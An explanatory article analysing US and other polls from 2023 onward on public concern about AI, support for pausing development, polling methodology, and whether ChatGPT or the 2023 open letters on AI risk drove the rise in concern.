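# Public opinion on AI in 2023: did ChatGPT or the open letters raise concern?

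## How much did concern about AI rise in 2023?

The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the first week of August 2023. It had hardly changed in the year before December 2022. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center published these figures that August in *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*. Alec Tyson, a research director at the Center, told TechNewsWorld that the 14-point rise in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion".

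AI also became a household subject during those eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, at the end of November 2022, and it passed 100 million monthly users within two months. Microsoft and Google followed with chatbots, and in March OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Two open letters, one in March and one in May, warned the public that AI might be dangerous on a very large scale, and many of the people who signed them had helped to build it. The rise therefore has at least two candidate causes, the technology and the letters, which arrived close together.

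| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 12–18 December 2022 | Pew asks about concern (38%) |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March 2023 | The pause letter, dated 22 March, becomes public |
| Early May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and warns about AI |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
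| 31 July–6 August 2023 | Pew asks about concern again (52%) |

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, gives 22 March as its publication date. But Mathews (2023) wrote on 30 March, in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, that it had come out "yesterday", and Stein-Perlman (2023) shared a link to it in *FLI open letter* in the early hours of 29 March. The institute had collected signatures from researchers before the letter went public, which may explain the gap. 29 March is the better date for comparisons with polls, because the polls are only days apart and a week's difference matters.

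The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio were among the first 1,300 or so signers, and by 5 May the institute had counted 27,565. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement (the CAIS statement from here on) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive signed it (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*), as did leaders of other AI labs and prominent academics.

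Signing the pause letter did not necessarily mean believing in doom. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study by two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports responses from 37 of the 143 early signers they contacted. Almost none had signed with any real hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it suggests that some signers signed largely to raise public concern.

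### How pollsters measure concern

A poll estimates the opinion of a whole country from a few thousand answers, so its accuracy depends heavily on who gives them. Pew uses a probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited at random. It now draws household addresses from a Postal Service list, writes to them, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part, so nearly every adult has a chance of being invited (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2023). Pew gives panelists without internet at home a tablet and a connection.

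The August 2023 survey had a cumulative response rate of about 3%. About 11% of the people the Center approached answered a recruitment survey, 71% of those it then invited agreed to join, 49% of those who joined were still active by August, and 87% of the active members answered that month's questions. The Center weights the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education, race, party and several other traits. Weighting can't correct for differences unrelated to those traits. For example, people who are willing to take online surveys might also be more accepting of new technology.

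YouGov, which polled Americans in 2023 on whether to pause AI development, uses an opt-in panel of people who signed up themselves. For *AI Technologies*, its August 2023 survey, YouGov drew a random sample of Americans from a Census Bureau survey and then looked in its panel for people who matched that sample. This method is cheaper and much faster, which helps when the news is changing quickly, but it depends on volunteers thinking like the non-volunteers they represent.

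The margin of error covers only chance variation from sampling. For Pew's December 2022 and August 2023 waves it was 1.4 percentage points, meaning that about 95 out of 100 such samples would land within 1.4 points of the result for the full population. The margin for a difference between two such waves is wider, roughly √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2 points, so a 14-point rise is far outside it.

The wording of a question can distort a poll's results more than sampling error does. If a pollster asks how worried people are that AI might wipe out humanity, some will report a worry they didn't have before they heard the question. This is prompted concern. If the pollster instead asks an open question about what dangers people see ahead, only those who already have AI in mind will mention it, and such unprompted mentions are usually much rarer. Neither is the true measure of concern, because they measure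 different things, and prompted concern can be high even when few people mention AI unprompted.

Only a question repeated in the same words, ideally to the same kind of sample, can show that concern rose. If one poll finds 46% worried in April and another finds 60% worried in July on a similar question, the difference may be due only to the wording. Few repeated questions cover 2023, and Pew's is the most reliable.

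### Pew's repeated question

In both waves, respondents first read a short definition of AI as technology that learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and reported how much they had heard about it. According to its published questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2023) then asked the main question, which was whether, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The Center shuffled the first two choices and always put the mixed answer last.

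The question names AI but no particular danger, so it falls somewhere between prompted concern and an unprompted mention. It is also about daily life, so someone who fears for their job or dislikes customer service bots can answer "more concerned" without having thought about extinction.

The Center has now asked it six times, and Pew Research Center (2026) gives the whole series:

| Field dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
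| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 survey used slightly different wording ("artificial intelligence computer programs"), so the first row is less comparable than the others. The December 2022 and August 2023 surveys, which matter most here, used identical wording and sampled 11,004 and 11,201 adults.

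The share of people giving the mixed answer fell by 10 points and the share giving the excited answer fell by 5, so most of the newly concerned had probably been ambivalent, and rather few had been enthusiasts. These are net changes, though, and individuals may have moved in every direction.

The two waves also surveyed largely the same people. The Center invited every active panel member to both, and of the 12,932 who were active in August 2023, only 571 had joined since December. The rise therefore came almost entirely from people changing their answers rather than from a change in who was answering.

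Hearing more about AI doesn't seem to fully explain the rise in concern. Between the two waves, the share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33%, while the share who had heard "a little" fell from 59% to 56% and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%. But in December, people who had heard more were less worried. Among those who had heard a lot, 31% were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. Pew Research Center gives no figure for those who had heard nothing, but the overall 38% implies about 46%, give or take several points of rounding.

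A separate test from the same December survey is consistent with this. In *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) asked respondents six questions about which everyday products use AI. Concern was 31% among people who got all six right and 42% among those who got two or fewer right.

So suppose that awareness had grown exactly as it did, while each group kept its December opinions. Concern in August would then have been

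0.33 × 31 + 0.56 × 39 + 0.10 × 46 ≈ 37%,

a point lower than in December. The actual figure was 52%. What happened is that concern rose inside the groups, by 16 points (to 47%) among those who had heard a lot and by 19 points (to 58%) among those who had heard a little. Excitement among the first group fell from 23% to 15%.

This rules out a simple version of the awareness story, in which people learn about AI and adopt the views of those who already knew about it, but other versions remain possible. "A little" is a broad category, and someone could have heard three times as much by August and still chosen it. Respondents also were not asked what they had heard. Someone who thought of AI as playlist recommendations in December might by summer have read about chatbots that make things up, or about scientists who feared for humanity's survival, and splitting the results by awareness doesn't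 separate these cases.

Fewer people had used ChatGPT than the publicity might suggest. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) found that in mid-March, just before the pause letter, 58% of adults had heard of it and 14% had tried it. By 17–23 July, 18% of adults had used it, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans haven't used ChatGPT*. These users made up 24% of those who had heard of it, which means about three quarters of adults had heard of it by then. Two weeks later, 52% of adults were concerned. Even if every user was among them, about 34 of those 52 points were people who had never used ChatGPT, so most of the concerned were not reacting to their own experience of it.

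In the same July survey, the Center asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots or that it would go too far. Not going far enough was the greater worry for 67%, and going too far for 31%. Among Democrats, 75% worried more that government would not go far enough, as did 59% of Republicans, with independents counted in the party they lean toward. The Center gave no option for people who had neither worry, so the results are better evidence of the direction of opinion than of its strength.

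Despite general unease about AI, more people thought it helped than hurt in five of the eight areas that Pew Research Center asked about in August, with each half of the sample asked about four. The gap was widest for finding products online, where 49% thought AI helped more than it hurt and 15% thought the opposite. More people also saw help than harm in making safe cars (37% to 19%), doctors' care (37% to 20%), looking after their own health and, by a smaller margin, finding accurate information. Views on policing were about even, and views on customer service were slightly negative (28% to 34%). Views on privacy were the most negative, with 53% saying AI hurt people's ability to keep personal information private and only 10% saying it helped. Between 35% and 49% were not sure on each item. Because there was no earlier wave for comparison, these answers show which areas worried people in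 August 2023 but not whether that worry had grown.

### Since 2023

Concern has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey wave since 2023. The latest, in June 2026, matched the 2023 figure, with a sample of 3,488 and a margin of error of 1.8 points. A brief scare over a few weeks of headlines therefore probably doesn't explain the rise, or at least not all of it.

Concern has not fallen as people have become more familiar with AI, either. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of adults were using ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 18% in 2023, though the question changed slightly in between. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

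In 2023, concern rose by similar amounts across ages, by 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the age groups then diverged, even though the total stayed flat. Concern among adults under 30 fell to 39% in 2024 and then rose to 55% in 2026, the first time a majority of them were more concerned than excited. Worry about work may be part of the reason, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Among Americans aged 50 to 64, concern has fallen from 59% in 2023 to 47%.

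## Did most Americans want AI development paused or slowed?

In polls from April 2023, between 51% and 69% of American adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, and at most 25% opposed one. But this support was not strong. It fell below half when a question specified legal enforcement, fewer than half wanted to slow development when they could choose the current pace instead, and hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem.

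### YouGov's pause question

On 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter became public, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It first told them that over a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter urging researchers to halt work on certain large AI systems for six months or more, and it quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those asked, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it (9% somewhat and 4% strongly) and 18% were not sure.

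This wording favors a yes because it told respondents how many technology leaders had signed the letter and what they feared, but not that anyone disagreed. The question is also vaguer than the letter, which set a threshold of GPT-4. Respondents could take "some kinds of AI development" to mean almost anything they disliked.

After feedback from journalists and social media users, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April and randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings. One was a bare question about a six-month pause. Another repeated the original wording. The third added that critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring large economic and social benefits.

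| Poll | What the question mentioned | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April | The letter, its fears and its critics | 60% | 20% |

Each of the three groups had about 333 people. For a result near 60%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 333), or about 2.7 points. Two such groups have to differ by roughly

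1.96 × √(2.7² + 2.7²) ≈ 7.5 points

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 4-point gap between 57% and 61% is well within that.

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. This is slightly stronger than the data support, because groups this small would usually not reveal a true difference of 5 points. But the test does address the main complaint about the first poll. People who read no arguments still backed a pause by 57% to 22%, with a margin of error of only about 5 points on the 57%, so the majority probably didn't depend on the letter's authority. However, these respondents had just answered a series of questions about human extinction, which may have made them more cautious.

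The fall from 69% to 61% on identical wording is harder to put down to chance. The first sample was so large that its standard error was only 0.3 points, so the margin for the difference is 1.96 × √(2.7² + 0.3²), or about 5.3 points, and the fall was 8. (The formula assumes random samples. YouGov's are not random, and weighting widens the margin somewhat, but probably not to 8 points.)

The switch from surveying all adults to surveying only citizens explains at most part of the fall. Suppose non-citizens made up a tenth of adults and all of them supported a pause, while support among citizens was 61%. Support among all adults would then be 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 65%, still 4 points below the earlier figure.

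The question order also changed. In the first poll, YouGov asked about the pause straight after a question on whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the second, it asked about the pause after questions about nine ways humanity might end. Extinction questions would seem likely to raise support for a pause, but seeing AI listed with nuclear war and pandemics may have made it look less urgent.

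Timing may have mattered more. The second poll took place nine to thirteen days after the letter, which gave critics more time to respond. Opposition rose from 13% to 19% while the undecided share hardly changed, as one would expect if critics had persuaded some supporters. But the first poll had three questions and the second was much longer, and the two may have attracted different volunteers. YouGov's repeats that summer were close to the lower figures, so the 69% looks like the outlier.

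### A more neutral version

Rethink Priorities, a research group, tried to check YouGov's result with a different sample and a more even-handed question. It polled 2,444 adults through Prolific, a paid-survey website, by 21 April at the latest (its write-up also gives the date as 14 April). It then used a statistical model to adjust the answers to reflect the US population.

Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas YouGov had given the number. The Rethink Priorities question also included a brief statement of other technology leaders' opposing view. Support was 51% and opposition 25%, with 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral framing might explain the lower support. The explicit neutral answer and the different panel may also have contributed.

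More people supported a pause than opposed it in every demographic group that Rethink Priorities examined. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and the oldest respondents were the most supportive. Views on a pause did not clearly differ by party, although Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of having a federal agency regulate AI. Rethink Priorities thought this might be because people imagined a pause that companies would impose on themselves, which would not raise the usual argument about the size of government.

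People could also support a pause without being pessimistic about AI. In the same poll, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse. In YouGov's second poll, people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

### The AI Policy Institute's polls

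The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American think tank that commissions polls and argues for tighter control of AI. Daniel Colson, its co-founder and director, had earlier co-founded a financial services company. AIPI introduced itself in August 2023 with a press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It described a need for an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", promised to fill that role, and planned to use its polls to press lawmakers to act. The release names no funders.

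AIPI had a position on the issue, but it paid YouGov, an established pollster, to do the fieldwork. The first poll surveyed 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023 and had a margin of error of 3.3 points.

In this poll, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 12% wanted to develop and deploy AI more quickly. AIPI also gave voters brief arguments and asked whether to "go slowly and deliberately" or speed up, and they split 82% to 8%. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts, reports the results of each question separately. Other accounts give only one set of figures. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports 72% for slowing down, while the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* reports 82% and 8%. AIPI's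 own release gives 72% and 8%, and seems to have combined figures from the two questions.

The release also gives two figures, 83% and 86%, for the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts lists the answers as 28% extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, which add up to 86%.

Support for slowing AI development fell as the proposals became more demanding. While 72% wanted to slow it down, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and only 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research. A quarter opposed such a pause, and the rest took neither side. AIPI reported that Republicans supported the legal pause by two to one. Less drastic rules had more support than the pause: 65% favoured making developers show that advanced models are safe before release, and 64% favoured a package of licences,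 safety evaluations and independent audits.

AIPI asked voters how concerned they were about AI eventually threatening the existence of the human race, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. Its release added these together and said that 76% of voters believed AI could pose such a threat. Without the "somewhat" group, the total is 43%. Someone can also be somewhat concerned about an outcome they think very unlikely, so the question doesn't measure belief.

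A second poll, of 1,118 voters on 2–6 September, mostly covered particular policies. In AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 73% of voters thought AI companies should be liable for harm from their technology and 11% thought they should not. Voters supported an official body to audit AI by 64% to 14%. They opposed open-sourcing powerful models, which means publishing them for anyone to use and modify, by 47% to 23%, according to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*.

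In the same release, 71% of voters preferred to err on the side of caution and 29% worried about too much caution. The question is weak because the cautious answer combined two claims, that AI's risks outweigh its benefits and that caution is the right response, and a voter could easily accept only one of them. The two shares also add up to 100%, so voters apparently could not answer that they were unsure.

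AI Impacts labels AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and notes that people answered many of its questions after reading arguments. A fair check for bias is to compare its results with other pollsters' results on the same questions. The CAIS statement allows the clearest comparison because every pollster used the same wording. In AIPI's July poll, 70% agreed with the statement and 11% disagreed. In June, YouGov's own poll had found 55% agreeing and 18% disagreeing, and Rethink Priorities had found 59% and 26%. AIPI's figure for agreement is 11 to 15 points higher. AIPI surveyed voters and the others surveyed all adults, which may account for some of the gap, but a long questionnaire about AI's dangers could also have made people more anxious.

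On other questions, AIPI's results were broadly in line with other polls. It found 56% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with 70% in Rethink Priorities' poll and 55% in a telephone poll by Monmouth University that January, though the wordings differed. Its 49% to 25% split on a legal pause was very close to Rethink Priorities' 51% to 25%. When the commercial pollster Ipsos asked in April which was the bigger risk, 75% of Americans chose unchecked development of AI and 21% chose government regulation slowing it down. So AIPI was probably right about which way the public leaned, but its percentages are less reliable.

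### When people could choose the current pace

AIPI asked people whether AI development should slow down or speed up. Some who chose "slow down" might have been content with the existing pace, and a question with a middle option would have let them say so.

The polling firm Public First asked 2,052 Americans about the pace of AI development on 19 March 2023, five days after GPT-4 came out and ten days before the pause letter became public. According to AI Impacts' list, the most common answer was to continue at around the same pace (39%), while 33% wanted to slow development and 11% wanted to accelerate it. Banning new AI research was a good idea to 24% and a bad one to 48%.

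The poll questions differ too much to credit the letter with the difference between this 33% and YouGov's 69% two weeks later. Public First asked about the general speed of development and offered the current pace as an option, while YouGov asked for a yes or no to a temporary pause that prominent people had just proposed. A person could reasonably want the current pace in general and still accept a six-month delay for some systems.

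*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a similar pattern in another 2023 survey. In it, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Very few people wanted AI to go faster, but when they could answer that the pace was fine, those who thought it too fast fell just short of a majority.

By 2026 a clear majority of American adults, 64%, thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. These are the newest figures, from a poll of 2,140 adults on a probability panel that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted on 24–28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Views now differ by party, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans choosing "too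 quickly".

The Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May 2026 found a higher share, 71%, saying AI was advancing too quickly, with 27% content with the pace and 2% who thought it too slow (YouGov, 2026). Three weeks later, YouGov found that 65% said "too quickly". Opinion may not have changed between the two polls. The May answers add up to 100%, so they don't include anyone who was unsure, while the later ones add up to 88%. Among people who gave an opinion in the later poll, 74% (65 out of 88) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

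CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll report from September 2026, found that Americans still wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### How much people cared

All of these answers were prompted. Open questions better measure salience, meaning how much an issue is on people's minds compared with other issues. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and less than 1% named AI, according to AI Impacts' summary *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023).

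Gallup's published tables have no separate row for AI. The nearest row, "Advancement of computers/technology", was under 1% in December 2023 and no more than 1% in any of the next six months (Gallup, 2024). In December, 16% of respondents named immigration, 16% the government or poor leadership, and 12% inflation. Some people who feared losing work to AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but only 2% named unemployment or jobs.

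Far more people express concern about AI when pollsters read them a list of issues, but AI still ranks low. When Fox News asked voters about 16 issues in 2023, 56% were extremely or very concerned about AI, which put it 13th. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, 72% of adults said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

AIPI acknowledged in its launch release that AI was less salient than other political issues, and attributed this to the technology's moderate effects so far. Given this low salience, many people had probably not considered a pause before a pollster raised it. Rethink Priorities warned that polls on such an unfamiliar subject might collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. Such answers can shift easily with wording or with the news. Support for a pause can still be sincere, since people hold real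 views on many things they seldom think about.

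## Did concern follow ChatGPT or the letters?

The timing suggests that concern followed the technology more than the letters, but doesn't prove it. Answers to questions that pollsters first asked in March or April 2023 and repeated later that year hardly changed, although one or both letters came out in between. More Americans also feared AI as a threat to humanity in January 2023 than in 2015, before either letter was published. However, pollsters don't seem to have asked the same question about concern just before and just after the pause letter, so that letter may have had an early effect that nobody measured.

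### What each explanation predicts

If ChatGPT caused the rise, concern should have started to grow in the winter of 2022–23, and much of the growth should have come before the pause letter went public on 29 March. The growth could have been gradual, because news of ChatGPT took time to spread. When Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 10,701 adults on 13–19 March, more than three months after the release, only 18% had heard a lot about ChatGPT.

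If the letters caused the rise, concern should have stayed flat until the end of March, jumped in the following days, and perhaps again after the CAIS statement. The jumps should have been largest on questions about human extinction, which was the subject of the CAIS statement.

GPT-4 could also have caused both the letters and the worry, if what alarmed the signers also alarmed other people. Concern would then have risen at about the same time as the letters, but not because of them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, makes a similar argument about ChatGPT. It argues that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and that the faster development then made more people worry about existential risk (here, the risk that AI destroys humanity). The paper offers this as a simpler explanation than some critics' view that talk of existential risk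 feeds hype and investment.

GPT-4 came out only 15 days before the pause letter, and few polls were taken in between. Pew ran a survey in that period, but its series on concern has no figure for March. A March figure would have shown how much of the 14-point rise came before the letter.

### Before the letters

The Monmouth University Poll telephoned 805 adults on 26–30 January 2023 and asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In all, 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in April 2015, when Monmouth had asked the same question. Most of the increase was among the very worried, who went from 16% to 25%. The 2023 poll had a wide margin of error, 5.7 points. If the 2015 poll of 1,005 people was as precise for its size, its margin was about 5.1 points, and the margin for the difference is

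√(5.7² + 5.1²) ≈ 7.6 points,

so the 11-point rise is probably real.

A majority therefore expressed this fear two months before the pause letter, but ChatGPT may not have caused it. The two polls were eight years apart, so the fear could have grown before ChatGPT's release. Worry was also about as common among people who had followed AI news closely as among those who had heard little or nothing, which would be odd if news about ChatGPT were responsible.

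Answers to Monmouth's more general questions had barely changed since 2015. In January 2023, 41% thought AI would do more harm than good (42% in 2015), and 73% thought machines that think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy (72% in 2015). These questions are closer to Pew's question about daily life than Monmouth's question on human existence is. The answers suggest that general unease had not risen much by the end of January, two months after ChatGPT's release. If so, most of the rise Pew found came later, in a period that includes GPT-4 and both letters. But a sample this small could easily have missed a rise of three or four points.

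GovAI, an AI governance research centre, also repeated an old question before the letters. The share of Americans who agreed that AI "requires careful management" rose from 83% in 2018 to 91% in early 2023. The share who totally agreed rose from 52% to 71%, which is more informative because almost anyone can agree with such a mild statement. AI Impacts dates the newer survey to 8 February and warns that the results were partial and might not be representative.

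Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, polled 1,194 likely voters in March. The exact date matters because the pause letter became public near the end of that month. Kacholia's *Voters Are Concerned About ChatGPT and Support More Regulation of AI* gives only the month. AI Impacts gives 24 March, and its dates for other polls are usually the last day of interviewing. That would put the poll five days before the letter and just after the release of GPT-4. In the poll, 56% preferred to slow AI progress even at some cost to growth and competitiveness, while 35% preferred the opposing argument. Yet 55% had heard "nothing at all" about ChatGPT before the pollster described it. Evidently, a majority could support slowing AI down without the letter's prompting and without knowing much about ChatGPT.

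### Questions repeated across the letters

Data for Progress asked about a federal agency to regulate AI in the March poll and again in September. Support was 62% and opposition 27% both times. Several other pollsters also repeated a question that year.

| Pollster | Question | Earlier | Later | Letter in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data for Progress | Support a federal AI agency | 62% (March) | 62% (September) | Both |
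| Ipsos | Government should act to prevent job losses from AI | 64% (published 9 March) | 63% (late April) | Pause letter |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry about AI only a little or not at all | 71% (April) | 68% (2–3 June) | CAIS statement |
| YouGov | Support a six-month pause | 57% (April) | 56% (June), 58% (August) | CAIS statement |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April) | 43% (November) | CAIS statement |

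Only the Data for Progress and Ipsos questions were asked before and after the pause letter, and both are about policy. Someone who already wanted an agency in March could have become much more frightened by September and still given the same answer. Each Data for Progress poll had about 1,190 respondents, so sampling error could also hide a change of up to about 4 points. These results make a large effect on demand for regulation unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about concern itself.

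Rethink Priorities asked a more relevant question, which was how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It polled 2,407 adults three to four days after the CAIS statement. Compared with April, the share who worried "a fair amount" had risen from 21% to 24%, and the share who did not worry at all had fallen from 27% to 24%. The other answers were unchanged.

Rethink Priorities summarised the change as a 52% "probability of superiority". Imagine picking one American at random in April and another in June, and noting which of them worries more. From the published percentages, the June person worries more in about 36% of such pairs, the April person in about 32%, and the two tie in about 31%. Counting each tie as half gives

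36 + 31/2 ≈ 52%.

No change would give a figure of 50%, which was within the range of uncertainty. The statement may have taken more than a few days to affect opinion, but news effects are often strongest at the start, and YouGov's later polls do not suggest a delayed rise.

Total support for the pause stayed flat from April to August, but strong support rose from 30% in June to 36% in August. Neither letter came out between the June and August polls. YouGov itself gives total support in August as 57%, presumably because of rounding, and describes it as similar to the April and June results.

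On 20 November, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults its April question about extinction again. It found that 18% were very concerned, almost exactly as in April, and 25% were somewhat concerned. The 3-point fall in the total is too small to be strong evidence of a decline, but there is no sign of the rise one would expect if the CAIS statement had frightened many people.

The pause letter could still have had a quick effect. YouGov first asked about extinction five days after the letter became public, so the 46% may already include a rise caused by the letter. Support for a pause fell between YouGov's two April polls, possibly because a brief effect of the letter was wearing off. An effect that short could hardly explain Pew's figure in August.

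People did not turn against text-generating AI during the months when ChatGPT became famous. According to AI Impacts' list, YouGov asked in late January and again in late May whether AI programs that generate text were good or bad for society. The share answering "good" rose from 13% to 19%, and the share answering "bad" went from 36% to 34%. If ChatGPT raised concern, it probably did so indirectly, for example by making people think more powerful AI was close.

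Some comparisons greatly exaggerate the letters' effect. In March, the median respondent in Public First's poll put the risk of human extinction from AI within a hundred years at 1%. In June, the median in Rethink Priorities' poll was 15% by 2100. But Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, while Rethink Priorities asked people for a percentage. The most common answer in June was still around 1%, and 13% of people said zero, while a long tail of high answers pulled the mean up to 26%. The change in format may explain the entire difference between the medians.

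### Surveys too far apart to separate the causes

Three other series show a rise but have no reading between ChatGPT's release and the letters. In Britain, YouGov (2023) has asked people since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the CAIS statement. No other cause rose in the 15 months between the last two surveys. Over about the same period, the share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for AI rose by 20 points to 64%. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both letters all came out in those 15 months.

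The Swiss evidence can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letters either. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023 about the use of AI in seven kinds of decision. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases. The researchers link these changes to the boom in generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images, but the letters also came out between the two surveys. The results do suggest that the rise in concern was not confined to the United States.

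The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for caution about AI, asked Americans on Prolific to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 178% of 6.9, so the growth was 78%. With about 300 people in each survey, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.7 points, just under the 5.4-point rise.

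The Observatory suggested that media coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, and at least 80% of the April participants knew the chatbot. However, the April survey also came after the pause letter. A year later the figure was 15%, so it grew little over the period that included the CAIS statement. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) reports that the figure then reached 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The report tentatively credits faster AI progress and a summer of news about "rogue AI", and cautions that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself because some participants did not take the questions seriously.

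### Could news about the letters have raised concern?

News coverage of the proposed pause could raise concern, at least briefly. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven groups of 50 Americans one news item each, several of them about the pause, and measured their concern about existential risk before and after on a scale from 0 to 10. Average concern rose by 1.5 points after a CNN interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused, and by 1.3 after a CNBC item in which the psychologist Gary Marcus argued for a six-month pause. The smallest rise was 0.7, after a Fox News video.

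These effects are large for a single news item and are probably overestimates. Every participant saw an item, so there was no comparison group. People who answer the same question twice within minutes may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. The Observatory also did not check whether the concern lasted.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a stronger test, based on three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Some people read headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. They did not consistently raise or lower worry about immediate harms. Many participants must have seen such warnings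 before 2024, so the effect might have been larger in 2023 on people new to them. Still, the result suggests that news of the letters mainly changed beliefs about catastrophe, whereas Pew's question was about daily life.

Search data fit this too. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Stewart, 2023) looked at Google searches up to February, before the letters. American searches for OpenAI had grown about fifteenfold since ChatGPT's release, and interest in AI in general had also risen. But Stewart could not tell whether ChatGPT had affected searches for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Searches about existential risk from AI rose quickly in the spring and later fell back, while concern in Pew's polls has not fallen back. GPT-4, the letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google came too close together for the searches to show which mattered most.

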